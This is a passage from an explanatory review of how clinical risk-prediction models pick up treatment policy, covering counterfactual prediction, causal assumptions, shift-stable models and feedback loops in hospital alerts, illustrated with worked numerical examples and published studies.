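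| Alaa and colleagues | Admission to intensive care | Cross-validation, 6,313 patients | Gains of 16% and 18% over two existing scores | More data on treatments would help | The label and its timing follow doctors' decisions; oxygen treatment hides illness |
| Cheng and colleagues | Next value of 24 measurements | Cross-validation, 8,043 patients | Better than repeating the last value for 14 to 20 of the 24 | Doctors order tests they expect to be informative | Forecasts include the effect of the usual treatment; bed transfers define recovery |

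## Why supervised learning picks up the treatment policy

Schulam and Saria give a general reason why past treatment can affect the estimates of all five models. Supervised learning picks up relationships that exist only because of the treatment policy, which is the rule or habit clinicians use to decide who gets which treatment. The argument needs one line of probability theory, and a small invented example shows how large the error can be.

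### The policy inside the estimate

Let *x* be everything the record contains about a patient when the model makes its estimate, *a* the treatment that clinicians give afterwards, and *Y* = 1 a death. Write π(*a*|*x*) for the share of patients with record *x* who receive treatment *a*. This function is the treatment policy. The law of total probability then gives

$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,P(Y=1\mid a,x)$$

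A supervised model estimates the average of a patient's risks under each treatment, weighted by how often clinicians chose that treatment for similar patients. A better algorithm or more records would not remove the influence of the treatment policy, because even a perfect fit would reproduce this weighted average.

Suppose a hospital treats pneumonia either on the ward or in intensive care, and the only feature is whether the patient has asthma.

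| | Die without intensive care | Die with intensive care | Go to intensive care | Learned risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 5% | 95% | 5.75% |
| No asthma | 10% | 4% | 10% | 9.4% |

If 95% of patients with asthma receive intensive care, and their risk of death is 5% with it and 20% without it, the model learns a risk of 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%. If 10% of the other patients receive intensive care, and their risks are 4% and 10%, it learns 0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 10% = 9.4%. The model therefore ranks patients with asthma as safer, although without intensive care they are twice as likely to die as the others. It is perfectly calibrated to the records, and its ranking is correct for patients who get the usual care.

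If the hospital then loses beds, or starts to trust the model, and sends only 10% of patients with asthma to intensive care, their risk becomes 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 20%, or 18.5%. The model still predicts 5.75%, although the disease and the patients are the same. The error could also be hard to spot in hospital totals. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with asthma, the model predicts about 90 deaths and about 103 occur, with all 13 extra deaths among the patients with asthma.

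*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves for a simple case that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, it has not changed patients' average outcomes. By the same formula, good calibration before adoption means that the model's estimates match average outcomes under the old treatment policy, and good calibration afterwards means that they match average outcomes under the new one. If both are true for every group of patients, the two policies produce the same average outcomes. If a model helps doctors save high-risk patients, monitoring should therefore show that it starts to overestimate their risk.

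### From recorded outcomes to potential outcomes

One remedy is to leave π out by estimating the risk under each treatment separately. This gives P(*Y* = 1|*a*, *x*), the death rate among patients who received treatment *a*. A doctor wants a slightly different quantity, the probability that this patient would die if given *a*. The potential outcome *Y*[*a*] is the outcome a patient would have under treatment *a*, whether or not the patient received it. Each patient has one potential outcome for every possible treatment, but the record contains only the one for the treatment given. The untreated risk is P(*Y*[∅] = 1|*x*), where ∅ means withholding the treatment in question.

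Schulam and Saria use two standard assumptions to connect the recorded death rate with the potential outcome. Consistency means that a patient who received *a* has the recorded outcome *Y* = *Y*[*a*]. The assumption of no unmeasured confounders means that, among patients with the same *x*, the choice of treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. For this to be true, *x* must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Then

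$$P(Y[a]=1\mid x)=P(Y[a]=1\mid A=a,x)=P(Y=1\mid A=a,x)$$

where *A* is the treatment the patient actually received. The first step uses the absence of unmeasured confounders. Patients who received *a* have the same potential outcomes, on average, as everyone else with that record. The second step uses consistency to replace the potential outcome with the recorded one.

Hospital data can violate either assumption. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) notes that health records often lump together different versions of a treatment. "Intensive care" may mean a ventilator for one patient and closer observation for another, so *Y*[intensive care] has no single meaning. Consistency also fails when one patient's treatment affects another's outcome. For example, isolating a patient with *C. difficile* protects the rest of the unit.

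An unmeasured confounder can cause a larger error. Suppose that of 2,000 patients with asthma, 1,000 have a severe form and 1,000 a mild form, but their records don't include severity. Without intensive care, 32% of the severe cases and 8% of the mild ones would die, which averages 20% as before. Doctors can see who is worse, so they send 990 of the severe cases and 910 of the mild ones to intensive care, still 95% overall. The 100 patients left on the ward include only 10 severe cases, and about 10.4% of the 100 die. Estimating the untreated risk from these records therefore gives about half the true figure.

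*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from PREDICT, a five-year cardiovascular risk model fitted to the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, the model estimates a risk of 11%. The estimate falls to 8% if she is entered as not taking the drugs, with everything else unchanged, although stopping them would probably not lower her risk. The likely explanation is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, both led doctors to prescribe the drugs and raised the risk of heart disease.

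Adding more features does not always help, because some features are consequences of the treatment or exposure. A study of more than 17 million British adults found a lower hazard of death from covid-19 among current smokers, in a model that also included respiratory disease. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so including it hid part of the harm. The study included a warning against reading the result causally, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, the result almost led France to leave smokers out of its shielding policies.

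If the record does contain severity, two standard methods can recover the 20%. Standardisation estimates the death rates of untreated severe and mild cases, 32% and 8%, and averages them over all 2,000 patients. Inverse probability weighting makes the untreated patients represent all patients with the same severity, so each of the 10 untreated severe cases counts 100 times and each of the 90 untreated mild cases about 11 times. Both methods depend heavily on the 10 severe cases. One more death among them would raise the estimated risk for severe cases by ten percentage points and the overall estimate by five.

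### Patients who always get the same treatment

If doctors had sent all 1,000 severe cases to intensive care, there would be no severe cases treated elsewhere to count. This would violate overlap, the condition that patients of every kind had some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. Boyer and colleagues call this condition positivity and list it as a third assumption.

Suppose every patient with asthma went to intensive care. The formula becomes 1 × 5% + 0 × *r*, where *r* is the death rate without intensive care. Any value of *r* fits the records equally well, so no method can recover it from them. A model can still produce an estimate. A logistic regression that assumes intensive care changes the odds of death by the same factor for everyone would take that factor from the patients without asthma and estimate *r* at 12.3%, but the true figure in the example is 20%. *Adversary-Free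 Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) describes such estimates as pure extrapolation, which depends on the model's assumptions and can be arbitrarily wrong.

Every patient in the 1990s pneumonia records was in hospital, so a counterfactual model fitted to those records could not have estimated the risk of treatment at home any better than the original models did.

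Randomised trials avoid confounding and lack of overlap because they assign treatment at random. Van Geloven and colleagues call trials the only source from which ordinary prediction methods can estimate risk under a chosen treatment. But trials are often small, and their strict entry rules exclude many hospital patients.

### Training only on untreated patients

Schulam and Saria remark that dropping all treated patients from the training data does not solve the problem for a developer who wants the untreated risk, because selection bias makes the remaining patients different from those the model will be used on.

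The remark is too strong as a general statement. With consistency, no unmeasured confounders and overlap, untreated patients with record *x* die at the same rate as everyone with record *x* would if untreated. In the first asthma example, a model trained only on ward patients would correctly learn 20% and 10%. People with asthma make up a smaller share of the untreated group, but this does not bias the estimate for people with or without asthma. The difference does matter if the model is too simple for the data. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship will fit best where untreated patients are most common.

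The remark is right when doctors had information that is not in the model's inputs. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova) shows that a model trained on untreated cases underestimates the risk without treatment if the riskier cases tended to get a treatment that lowered their risk. The 10.4% in the severity example is an underestimate of this kind.

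Supervised learning also picks up the treatment policy when treatment decisions continue after the prediction, which is the situation Schulam and Saria study. If doctors treat patients whose signs get worse, the patients who go a whole day without treatment are mostly the ones who stayed well, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of going untreated. The bias can also go the other way. Patients must survive until the afternoon to start treatment then, so dropping everyone who later got treatment leaves too many early deaths in the data. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

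Developers often restrict their data to patients who received a treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such a model estimates how patients like those doctors chose for ECMO fare on it, but not how they would fare without it.

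Coston and colleagues propose a method for cases where the training data include a confounder that the model cannot use when making a prediction, which they call runtime confounding. In their main example, child-welfare staff decide whether to investigate a report based partly on what a caller says. The call is on record, but the software cannot analyse it in time for the decision. In a hospital, severity might appear only in free-text notes that researchers can code later.

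Their simpler method has two stages:

1. Among untreated patients, fit a model that predicts the outcome from all the features, including the one that will be missing later.
2. Use that model to give every patient, treated or not, a predicted untreated risk. Then fit a second model that predicts this number from only the features available at the bedside.

In the severity example, the first stage gives 32% and 8%, and the second averages them over all patients with asthma to get 20%. It would not work to guess each patient's severity from the other features and enter the guess into a model trained on untreated patients, because the guess adds no information beyond those features.

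Their preferred version also models the probability of treatment. It corrects the first-stage predictions using the first-stage model's errors on untreated patients, giving more weight to the kinds of patients who rarely go untreated. Statisticians call such methods doubly robust. The error in the result depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two moderately good models can give an accurate result. The method still can't correct for unrecorded confounders.

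### Checking an estimate of untreated risk

Even a correct estimate of untreated risk is hard to check, because many of the patients in the test data received treatment. Ordinary test scores compare the estimates with what happened under usual care, so models that predict risk under usual care tend to score better.

Boyer and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data in which about half of the people get a treatment. They fitted an ordinary regression that ignored treatment and another that used inverse probability weights to predict the outcome without treatment. They compared the models by mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. On the recorded outcomes, the ordinary model looked better, with an error of 2.9 against 5.5 for the weighted model. Because the data were simulated, they could also calculate the error if nobody had received treatment,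 and the ordinary model was then worse, at 3.6 against 1.0. Applying the weights to the test data as well also gave 3.6 and 1.0.

The next analysis used data from an American study of heart disease to predict ten-year risk in people who do not take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The data included 4,149 eligible participants and 288 cardiovascular events. On recorded outcomes, the ordinary model again had a slightly lower error than the other model, 0.069 against 0.072. But on a doubly robust estimate of the error in a statin-free population, the ordinary model had the higher error, 0.090 against 0.087. It also generally underestimated statin-free risk.

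The real data support the argument less strongly than the simulation does. The difference of 0.003 is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Three methods of estimating the weighted model's AUROC without statins gave 0.73, 0.75 and 0.78. These estimates should agree if the methods' helper models are right, so Boyer and colleagues conclude that at least one helper model is probably wrong. A hospital that buys a counterfactual model therefore needs to trust both the assumptions behind its estimates and those behind the test of them.

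### The Counterfactual Gaussian Process

The examples so far involve a single decision. In a hospital, a bad blood result prompts a treatment, the treatment changes the next result, and that result prompts another decision, all at irregular times. Schulam and Saria designed the Counterfactual Gaussian Process for such data. It forecasts a measurement's future trajectory under a specified sequence of treatments.

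The training data for each patient are a list of times, each with a measurement, a treatment or both. The method divides the probability of each entry into three parts:

- The event model gives the probability that an entry occurs at a certain time, and that it is a measurement, a treatment or both.
- The outcome model, a Gaussian process, gives the probability of the measured value, given all earlier measurements and treatments.
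- The action model gives the probability of each type of treatment, given the patient's history and any value just measured.

Fitting means choosing the parameters that maximise the following sum over all patients:

$$\sum_j \log p(y_j\mid t_j,H_j)+\sum_j \log\big[\lambda(t_j)\,p(a_j,z_j\mid t_j,y_j,H_j)\big]-\int_0^\tau\lambda(s)\,ds$$

Here $y_j$ and $a_j$ are the measurement and treatment at time $t_j$, $z_j$ marks which of the two occurred, $H_j$ is the history before that time, λ is the rate at which entries occur, and τ is the end of the record. The first sum fits the outcome model, and the second fits the timing and choice of measurements and treatments. The integral covers the periods without entries, so a model that predicts an entry every ten minutes scores badly on an hour with none.

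To forecast a patient's course without treatment, the user needs only the outcome model. The user enters the patient's history so far and a future with no treatments. To forecast the course under another plan, such as dialysis every morning, the user enters those treatments instead. An ordinary Gaussian process of the same form can forecast only the course under usual care.

Schulam and Saria call the second sum an adjustment for the dependence between treatments and later outcomes. In their application to real kidney patients, however, they assume that the event and action models share no parameters with the outcome model. The second sum and the integral then do not affect the outcome model, and the researchers leave both unspecified. The remaining model is a regression that includes every recorded treatment. Each dialysis session adds a short-term effect and a lasting effect to the forecast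 of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Most of the protection against a change of policy therefore comes from recording the treatments, modelling their effects correctly and satisfying the assumptions.

Those assumptions include consistency and a continuous-time version of no unmeasured confounders. The latter means that, at every moment, the timing and choice of treatment may depend on the recorded history but not on anything unrecorded that predicts how the patient will do. It fails, for example, if a nurse calls a doctor because a patient looks grey and nobody records the patient's colour.

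The third assumption is that measurement times are non-informative. Given the patient's history, a value measured at 3 a.m. must have the same distribution as the value the patient would have had then if nobody had measured it. This is doubtful in hospitals, where staff take extra readings from patients who worry them. The method also needs overlap, meaning that similar patients have received the treatment plans it forecasts. The paper doesn't state this assumption, although it is as necessary as the others. Without overlap, the fitted curves still produce forecasts for plans that no similar patient ever received.

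Schulam and Saria acknowledge that data cannot confirm these assumptions, and the asthma example shows why. The death rate on the ward was 10.4%. This could mean that severity played no part in who stayed there and the untreated risk is 10.4%, or that doctors kept the milder cases there and the untreated risk is 20%, and the records would be identical either way. Without any assumption about the 95% of patients who went to intensive care, the data limit the untreated risk only to between 0.5% and 95.5%. Schulam and Saria suggest sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the answer would change if the assumptions were wrong by a given amount, but someone who knows the ward still has to judge how wrong they might be.

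Later models build on the same idea. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of the field, describes work that combines a Gaussian process for outcomes with a model of treatment times, which lets users simulate a new treatment policy as well as a fixed plan. It warns that continuous-time models can help evaluate policies only if their developers treat uncertainty, overlap and confounding as primary concerns.

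### Shift-stable models

Some developers want a model that keeps working when a particular clinical habit changes, but do not need a forecast for every treatment. A shift-stable model uses only relationships that its developers expect to hold when specified parts of practice change. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria build such models in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2019) from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects.

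Their example is a model that estimates the probability of lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use:

```
smoking (not recorded) ----> lung cancer ----> chest pain
        |                                          ^
        +--------------> aspirin ------------------+
                            ^
                            |
              prescribing habits (may change)
```

Smoking causes lung cancer, lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves chest pain. The developers expect these biological effects to be the same everywhere. Doctors also prescribe aspirin to smokers because smokers are at risk of heart disease, but prescribing varies between hospitals, so the developers mark the arrows into aspirin in their causal diagram as liable to change.

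An ordinary model uses aspirin as a sign that a patient smokes, which works only while doctors prescribe aspirin mainly to smokers. Dropping aspirin from the model is not enough, because chest pain also depends on who takes aspirin. A developer who can only keep or drop features has to drop both aspirin and chest pain, and the model then predicts the average risk for every patient.

Subbaswamy and colleagues instead remove the unstable arrows from the graph, a step they call graph surgery. The model treats aspirin as if someone had assigned it regardless of smoking:

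$$P(\text{cancer}\mid \text{pain},do(\text{aspirin}))\propto P(\text{cancer})\,P(\text{pain}\mid \text{cancer},\text{aspirin})$$

The *do* means that aspirin is assigned by an outside intervention. Knowing that a patient received aspirin still helps to interpret the pain, because pain despite aspirin is more worrying, but it is no longer evidence about whether the patient smokes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of patients smoke, and that 5% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer, or 2% of all patients. Doctors give aspirin to 60% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. Among patients on aspirin, 40% of those with cancer have chest pain, compared with 10% of those without. For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, the ordinary model gives a 13.2% probability of cancer and the shift-stable model gives 7.5%. While prescribing stays the same, 13.2% is correct, and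 the shift-stable model's estimate is too low because it leaves out useful information. If doctors start giving aspirin to smokers and non-smokers equally often, 7.5% becomes correct, and the ordinary model's estimate is nearly twice as high as it should be.

Unlike the Counterfactual Gaussian Process, the method tolerates some unmeasured confounders, such as smoking in this graph. But it works only if the graph is right, and it does not protect against changes that nobody marked. For some graphs, no stable model exists. The algorithm tries every combination of features and reports failure if none works.

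The loss of accuracy also appears in hospital data. In *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) tested a model for detecting a type of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in records of 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had the condition. This stable model replaced a blood-clotting result with an estimate of what it would have been without the patient's drugs and chronic diseases. To create a shift, they removed 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the positive predictive value across thresholds. The ordinary model scored higher than the stable one on data with the same distortion (0.45 against 0.38), but lower on undistorted data (0.24 against 0.30).

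Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, later compared three levels of caution in models that predict death in intensive care. They trained the models at one hospital and tested them there and at two others, using 24,787 patients in all. They added an artificial feature, the time of day of laboratory tests. Deaths were associated with morning tests at the first hospital and night tests at the third, but not with test timing at the second. The table gives the median AUROC over 100 random splits of the data.

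| Model | First hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores possible shifts | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Guards against changes in test timing and type of admission | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Guards against every shift found in the data | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Guarding against two chosen shifts lowered the model's performance by 0.05 at the home hospital and raised it by only 0.02 at the third, even though the researchers had built the reversal into the data. Guarding against every shift made the model worse at all three hospitals. The method therefore helps only if a developer can predict which habits will change, and if those habits change a lot.

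A stable model is also not necessarily suitable for treatment decisions. The cancer model estimates the probability that a patient already has cancer, not the outcome of any treatment.

### Choosing which risk to predict

Usual-care risk is the right target when nobody will use the estimate to change the treatment in question. A bed manager who expects 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them with asthma, needs to know that 185 will go to intensive care under the present policy and that about 90 will die. Using the untreated risks would give 110 deaths, which is the wrong number for planning because the manager wants to predict what will happen under the policy. The forecast still has to change when the policy does.

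Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend ordinary prediction models on broader grounds. They were responding to an article's conclusion that any non-causal prediction model may be futile or even harmful, which they call overstated and misleading. In their view, a clinical prediction model should estimate how likely an outcome is and need not show what would happen if someone changed a risk factor. Van Geloven and colleagues, who criticize ordinary models, accept uses such as care planning and psychological support.

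The defence is weaker when the estimate guides a treatment that affects the predicted outcome. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that a person's risk under usual care does not show whether more treatment would help or less would be safe. They give QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide who should take statins, as an example of a model that can produce misleadingly low risks. Its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up, so a person may appear to be at low risk partly because similar people later took the drug.

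Untreated risk is not always enough either. If only one intensive care bed is free, the doctor needs to know who would benefit most. In the asthma example, intensive care lowers the risk of death by 15 percentage points for a patient with asthma and by 6 points for one without. Coston and colleagues add that the benefit alone can also mislead. Two patients may gain equally from an invasive operation, but a doctor might advise against it for the one who would probably recover without it.

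Repeated visits cause a further difficulty, which *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows with records of 4 million people in Britain. Suppose a model includes both systolic blood pressure and the effect of blood pressure drugs as measured in trials. A patient with a pressure of 140 starts the drugs and returns with 130. The model lowers its risk estimate once for the drugs and again for the lower pressure, even though the drugs reduce risk mostly by lowering blood pressure. One solution is to keep using 140, the last value before treatment.

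Fixing a model's weights at their causal values can also make its ordinary predictions worse. In a version that covers many treatments, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.5 percentage points. Sperrin and colleagues reduced this to 0.1 by combining an ordinary prediction model, which estimates the risk at the first visit if nothing changes, with a causal model, which adds or subtracts the effect of each later change. This is a sensible compromise between ordinary prediction and causal modelling, but it requires knowing how each treatment works. It also assumes that two treatments that lower blood pressure equally have the same effect on heart disease through blood pressure.

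Published papers do not always make clear which risk their models are meant to predict, and they use terms inconsistently. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* (2026) uses "treatment-naive" for the risk of patients who never receive treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) uses the same term for traditional models that do not explicitly account for how their predictions influence treatment. A "treatment-naive" model for asthma and pneumonia would predict a risk of 20% under the first meaning and 5.75% under the second. Van Geloven and colleagues want reporting guidelines to require developers to state which decision a model supports and what treatment its predicted risk assumes.

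Predicting a patient's risk without treatment is difficult for the alerts that hospitals use on ordinary wards. An alert leads a nurse to examine the patient, and what follows depends on what the nurse finds, so there is no single treatment to withhold. Predicting the risk with no care at all would be useless, because every patient on a ward gets some care. A more useful target would be the risk if no rapid-response nurse came but the ward's other care continued. To estimate that risk, a hospital would need to record every rapid-response visit and the reason for it.

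## Simulated patients: changing the policy while the patients stay the same

Hospital records show how each patient fared under only one course of treatment, so they cannot show how a model would change if the same patients were treated under a different policy. In a simulation, researchers write rules for how invented patients get better or worse, choose a treatment policy, and train a model on the resulting records. They can then change only the policy, generate new records, and train the model again. Apart from chance, any difference between the two models comes from the change in policy. The researchers also know what would have happened to every patient without treatment, which real records never show for treated patients.

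The size of any effect in a simulation depends on the invented rules. A simulation can therefore show that an error is possible and which step produces it, but not how often it happens in hospitals or how many patients it harms. Some researchers start from real intensive care records and simulate only the model's effect on care. This makes the patients realistic, but they still have to assume how much an alert changes the outcome, and the results depend heavily on that assumption.

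### Three treatment policies and one set of test patients

Schulam and Saria included a simulation of this kind in their 2017 paper. Each simulated patient spends 24 hours in hospital, where staff record a single severity marker at random times, with high values meaning good health. Patients are equally likely to belong to any of three hidden classes, in which the marker falls all day, falls and then levels off, or stays stable. The only treatment raises the marker by a fixed amount for two hours, and a second dose within those two hours adds nothing.

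At each measurement, the policy sets the probability that the patient gets the treatment. Policies A and B both calculate it from *m*, the patient's average marker over the previous two hours:

$$P(\text{treat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wm}}$$

The weight *w* is −0.5 under policy A and 0.5 under policy B. A patient whose marker averages −1 therefore has a 62% chance of treatment under A and 38% under B, while a patient whose marker averages +1 has a 38% chance under A and 62% under B. Policy A treats sicker patients more often, as most hospitals would, and policy B treats healthier patients more often.

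Policy C multiplies policy A's probability by 0.2 for patients whose marker falls all day, 0.9 for those whose marker levels off and 0.5 for those whose marker stays stable. The records do not include these three classes, so they are an unmeasured confounder. They represent a doctor's private impression of how a patient's condition will change.

The researchers trained an ordinary Gaussian process and a Counterfactual Gaussian Process on records from each policy. Both models have the same form, but the ordinary one forecasts the marker under usual care, while the counterfactual one forecasts it without further treatment. Each trained model then scored the same test patients after 12 hours under policy A. The score is the forecast for hour 24, reversed and rescaled so that 0 is the lowest risk and 1 the highest. A patient counted as at risk if the marker would have ended the day below zero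 without treatment.

| Model and training policy | Average change in score from policy A | Agreement with policy-A ranking | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, policy A | 0 | 1 | 0.853 |
| Ordinary, policy B | 0.083 | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| Ordinary, policy C | 0.162 | 0.640 | 0.806 |
| Counterfactual, policy A | 0 | 1 | 0.872 |
| Counterfactual, policy B | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| Counterfactual, policy C | 0.128 | 0.562 | 0.829 |

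The agreement column gives Kendall's τ, the share of patient pairs that two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.857 means that the models rank about 7% of pairs in opposite orders.

The ordinary model's score for the same patient changed by an average of eight points out of 100 between policies A and B, only because the hospital that supplied the training records had treated other people differently. The counterfactual model's scores hardly changed. The ordinary model's AUROC fell by 0.021, which is modest for a complete reversal of who gets treated. The change in individual scores matters more in practice, because a hospital with a fixed alert threshold would alert staff to different patients.

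Policy C breaks the assumption of no unmeasured confounders, and the counterfactual model was no longer stable. Its rankings under policies A and C agreed less with each other than the ordinary model's did. Its AUROC under policy C was 0.829, which was higher than the ordinary model's under the same policy but lower than that of an ordinary model trained under policy A. A developer who cannot rule out hidden reasons for treatment therefore cannot count on stability, the method's main attraction.

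The experiment also favours the counterfactual model in several ways. Schulam and Saria generated the data from a mixture of three Gaussian processes with a fixed treatment effect, the same structure the counterfactual model assumes, so the model only had to estimate the parameters. They tested both models on the untreated outcome, which the ordinary model does not try to predict. The simulated change is also unusual, since few hospitals treat healthier patients more often. Schulam and Saria write that the instability persisted under other policies, but they give figures only for these three. A more ordinary change, such as treating sick patients slightly earlier, would presumably affect the scores less.

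### Dialysis forecasts that nobody could check

Schulam and Saria also trained the Counterfactual Gaussian Process on data from real patients. They selected 428 people with abnormal creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, from a public intensive care database. The data included the times at which each patient received any of three types of dialysis, and an average of 34 creatinine results per patient. The researchers used 300 patients to train the model, 50 to choose the number of classes and 78 to test it.

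They gave the model the dialysis that patients actually received and compared its creatinine forecasts with the values the laboratory later recorded. The average error was 0.39 over the next 24 hours and 0.62 over the 24 hours after that, presumably in milligrams per decilitre, the usual American unit. A version that ignored dialysis had errors larger by 0.07 and 0.09, so information about dialysis improves the forecasts somewhat. A version that included dialysis but treated all patients as one class had errors larger by 0.04 and 0.03.

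Schulam and Saria acknowledge, however, that they could not evaluate the "what if" curves without a prospective experiment. One patient had dialysis about once a day and improved steadily, and the model forecast that the improvement would have stopped if the dialysis had stopped early. Another went without dialysis for the last 100 hours and did not improve, and the model forecast an improvement under daily treatment. Both forecasts are plausible, since dialysis removes creatinine from the blood. But neither patient was treated that way, so there are no results to compare with the forecasts.

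Accurate forecasts under the real treatment are weak evidence that the curves are right. Doctors often stop dialysis because a patient's kidneys are recovering. A model fitted to such records could learn that creatinine tends to stay low after dialysis stops. It would then forecast most recorded values well but be badly wrong about a patient whose dialysis stopped too soon.

### Alerts that prevent the events they predict

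The 2017 simulation changed the treatment policy independently of the model, so it did not include a feedback loop, in which the model's own alerts change the policy.

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, and 1,000 of them arrive with fast breathing. Under existing care, 20% of these 1,000 deteriorate, compared with 2% of the other 9,000. A model trained on the hospital's records learns these two risks, and the hospital sets the alert threshold at 10%.

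1. In the first year, nurses respond to an alert for every patient with fast breathing and prevent 60% of the deteriorations. Only 80 of the 1,000 patients deteriorate instead of 200. The record lists the 120 patients whom the nurses saved as negatives, just like patients who were never in danger.
2. The hospital retrains the model on that year's records. The estimate for fast breathing falls to 8%, which is below the threshold.
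3. The alerts for these patients stop, and in the second year 200 of them deteriorate.
4. The hospital retrains the model again, the estimate returns to 20%, and the alerts resume.

Keeping the old records in the training data only slows this process. If the hospital adds each new year's records to those from the original year, the estimate is 14% after one year of alerts, 12% after two, and below 10% after six.

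The 8% correctly estimates risk under usual care, which now includes the nurses' visits. Using it to decide whether the visits are still necessary is a mistake.

The model also looks worse before anyone retrains it. In the first year, the positive predictive value of its alerts falls from 20% to 8% and its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.61. A hospital that judged the model on these figures might switch it off, even though using it prevented 120 deteriorations that year.

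Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in a 2019 perspective article, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. They argue that the more a model and the care it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They think refitting may not be the best response, and recommend that developers include the interventions in the model and that hospitals keep monitoring its performance.

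In a reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims…*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) agree about the problem but consider the proposed solution insufficient. They argue that a model used to decide who needs an intervention should predict untreated risk, which requires causal methods and not just an extra term in an ordinary regression. They add that updating a successful model makes the underestimation of risk worse.

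The fast-breathing example supports the reply but also shows a difficulty with the causal approach. A developer could add "nurse visit" as a feature, but once every patient with fast breathing gets a visit, the new records contain no such patients who went without one. The model has caused a failure of overlap. Only the records from before the alerts contain the 20%, and they become less relevant as the rest of the hospital's care changes.

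Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated these effects with much more realistic data in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. They took the records of 130,000 critical care admissions and simulated the use of models that predict death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within five days of admission to intensive care. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), they studied three scenarios:

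- A hospital used a model for predicting death and then retrained it once. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of event-free patients who set off no alert.
- A hospital used a kidney injury model and later created a new model for predicting death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital introduced both models at the same time. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

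HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* adds that the researchers held sensitivity, the share of events a model catches, at 90% when they measured the loss from retraining. The loss therefore appears as extra false alarms. For example, a model with a specificity of 80% falsely flags 180 of every 900 survivors. If it loses 9% to 39% of that specificity, it falsely flags between 245 and 461 of them.

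Vaid and colleagues explain that when staff prevent an event, the record still shows how ill the patient was on arrival but no longer shows a bad outcome. This weakens the link between illness and outcome that later models need to learn. The second scenario may be the most troublesome for hospitals, because the model that becomes less accurate is not the one that changed the records. If an alert about failing kidneys saves lives, a model later built to predict death will learn from records in which poor kidney results look less dangerous than they are without the alert. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* quotes the researchers calling this a "model-eat-model world".

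The wide ranges suggest that the losses depend heavily on the settings, so none of these figures is a forecast for a particular hospital. Vaid and colleagues recommend that developers simulate their own updating plan at every site before introducing a model.

Retraining can improve a model when its predictions have not altered the records it learns from. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested an emergency triage model on six years of later records. The model's average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. The study only simulated the model's use, so the predictions had not affected these records.

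### Predictions that bring about the outcome

A forecast of poor survival can also come true because doctors withhold treatment in response to it. In an example by van Amsterdam and colleagues, a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease and wants to spare some of them the side effects. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. The centre then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with better forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

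Suppose there are 500 patients with slow tumours and 500 with fast tumours. With radiotherapy, 60% of those with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours live six months. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours, and only 20% of them then live six months, so 100 fewer people survive that long. Yet the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, with its AUROC rising from 0.60 to 0.71, because the group with the poor forecast does even worse.

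Whether a change in AUROC is good or bad depends on what the model predicts, who gets treated because of its predictions, and what doctors did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple setting in which the old policy was to treat everyone or no one.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Old policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
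| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

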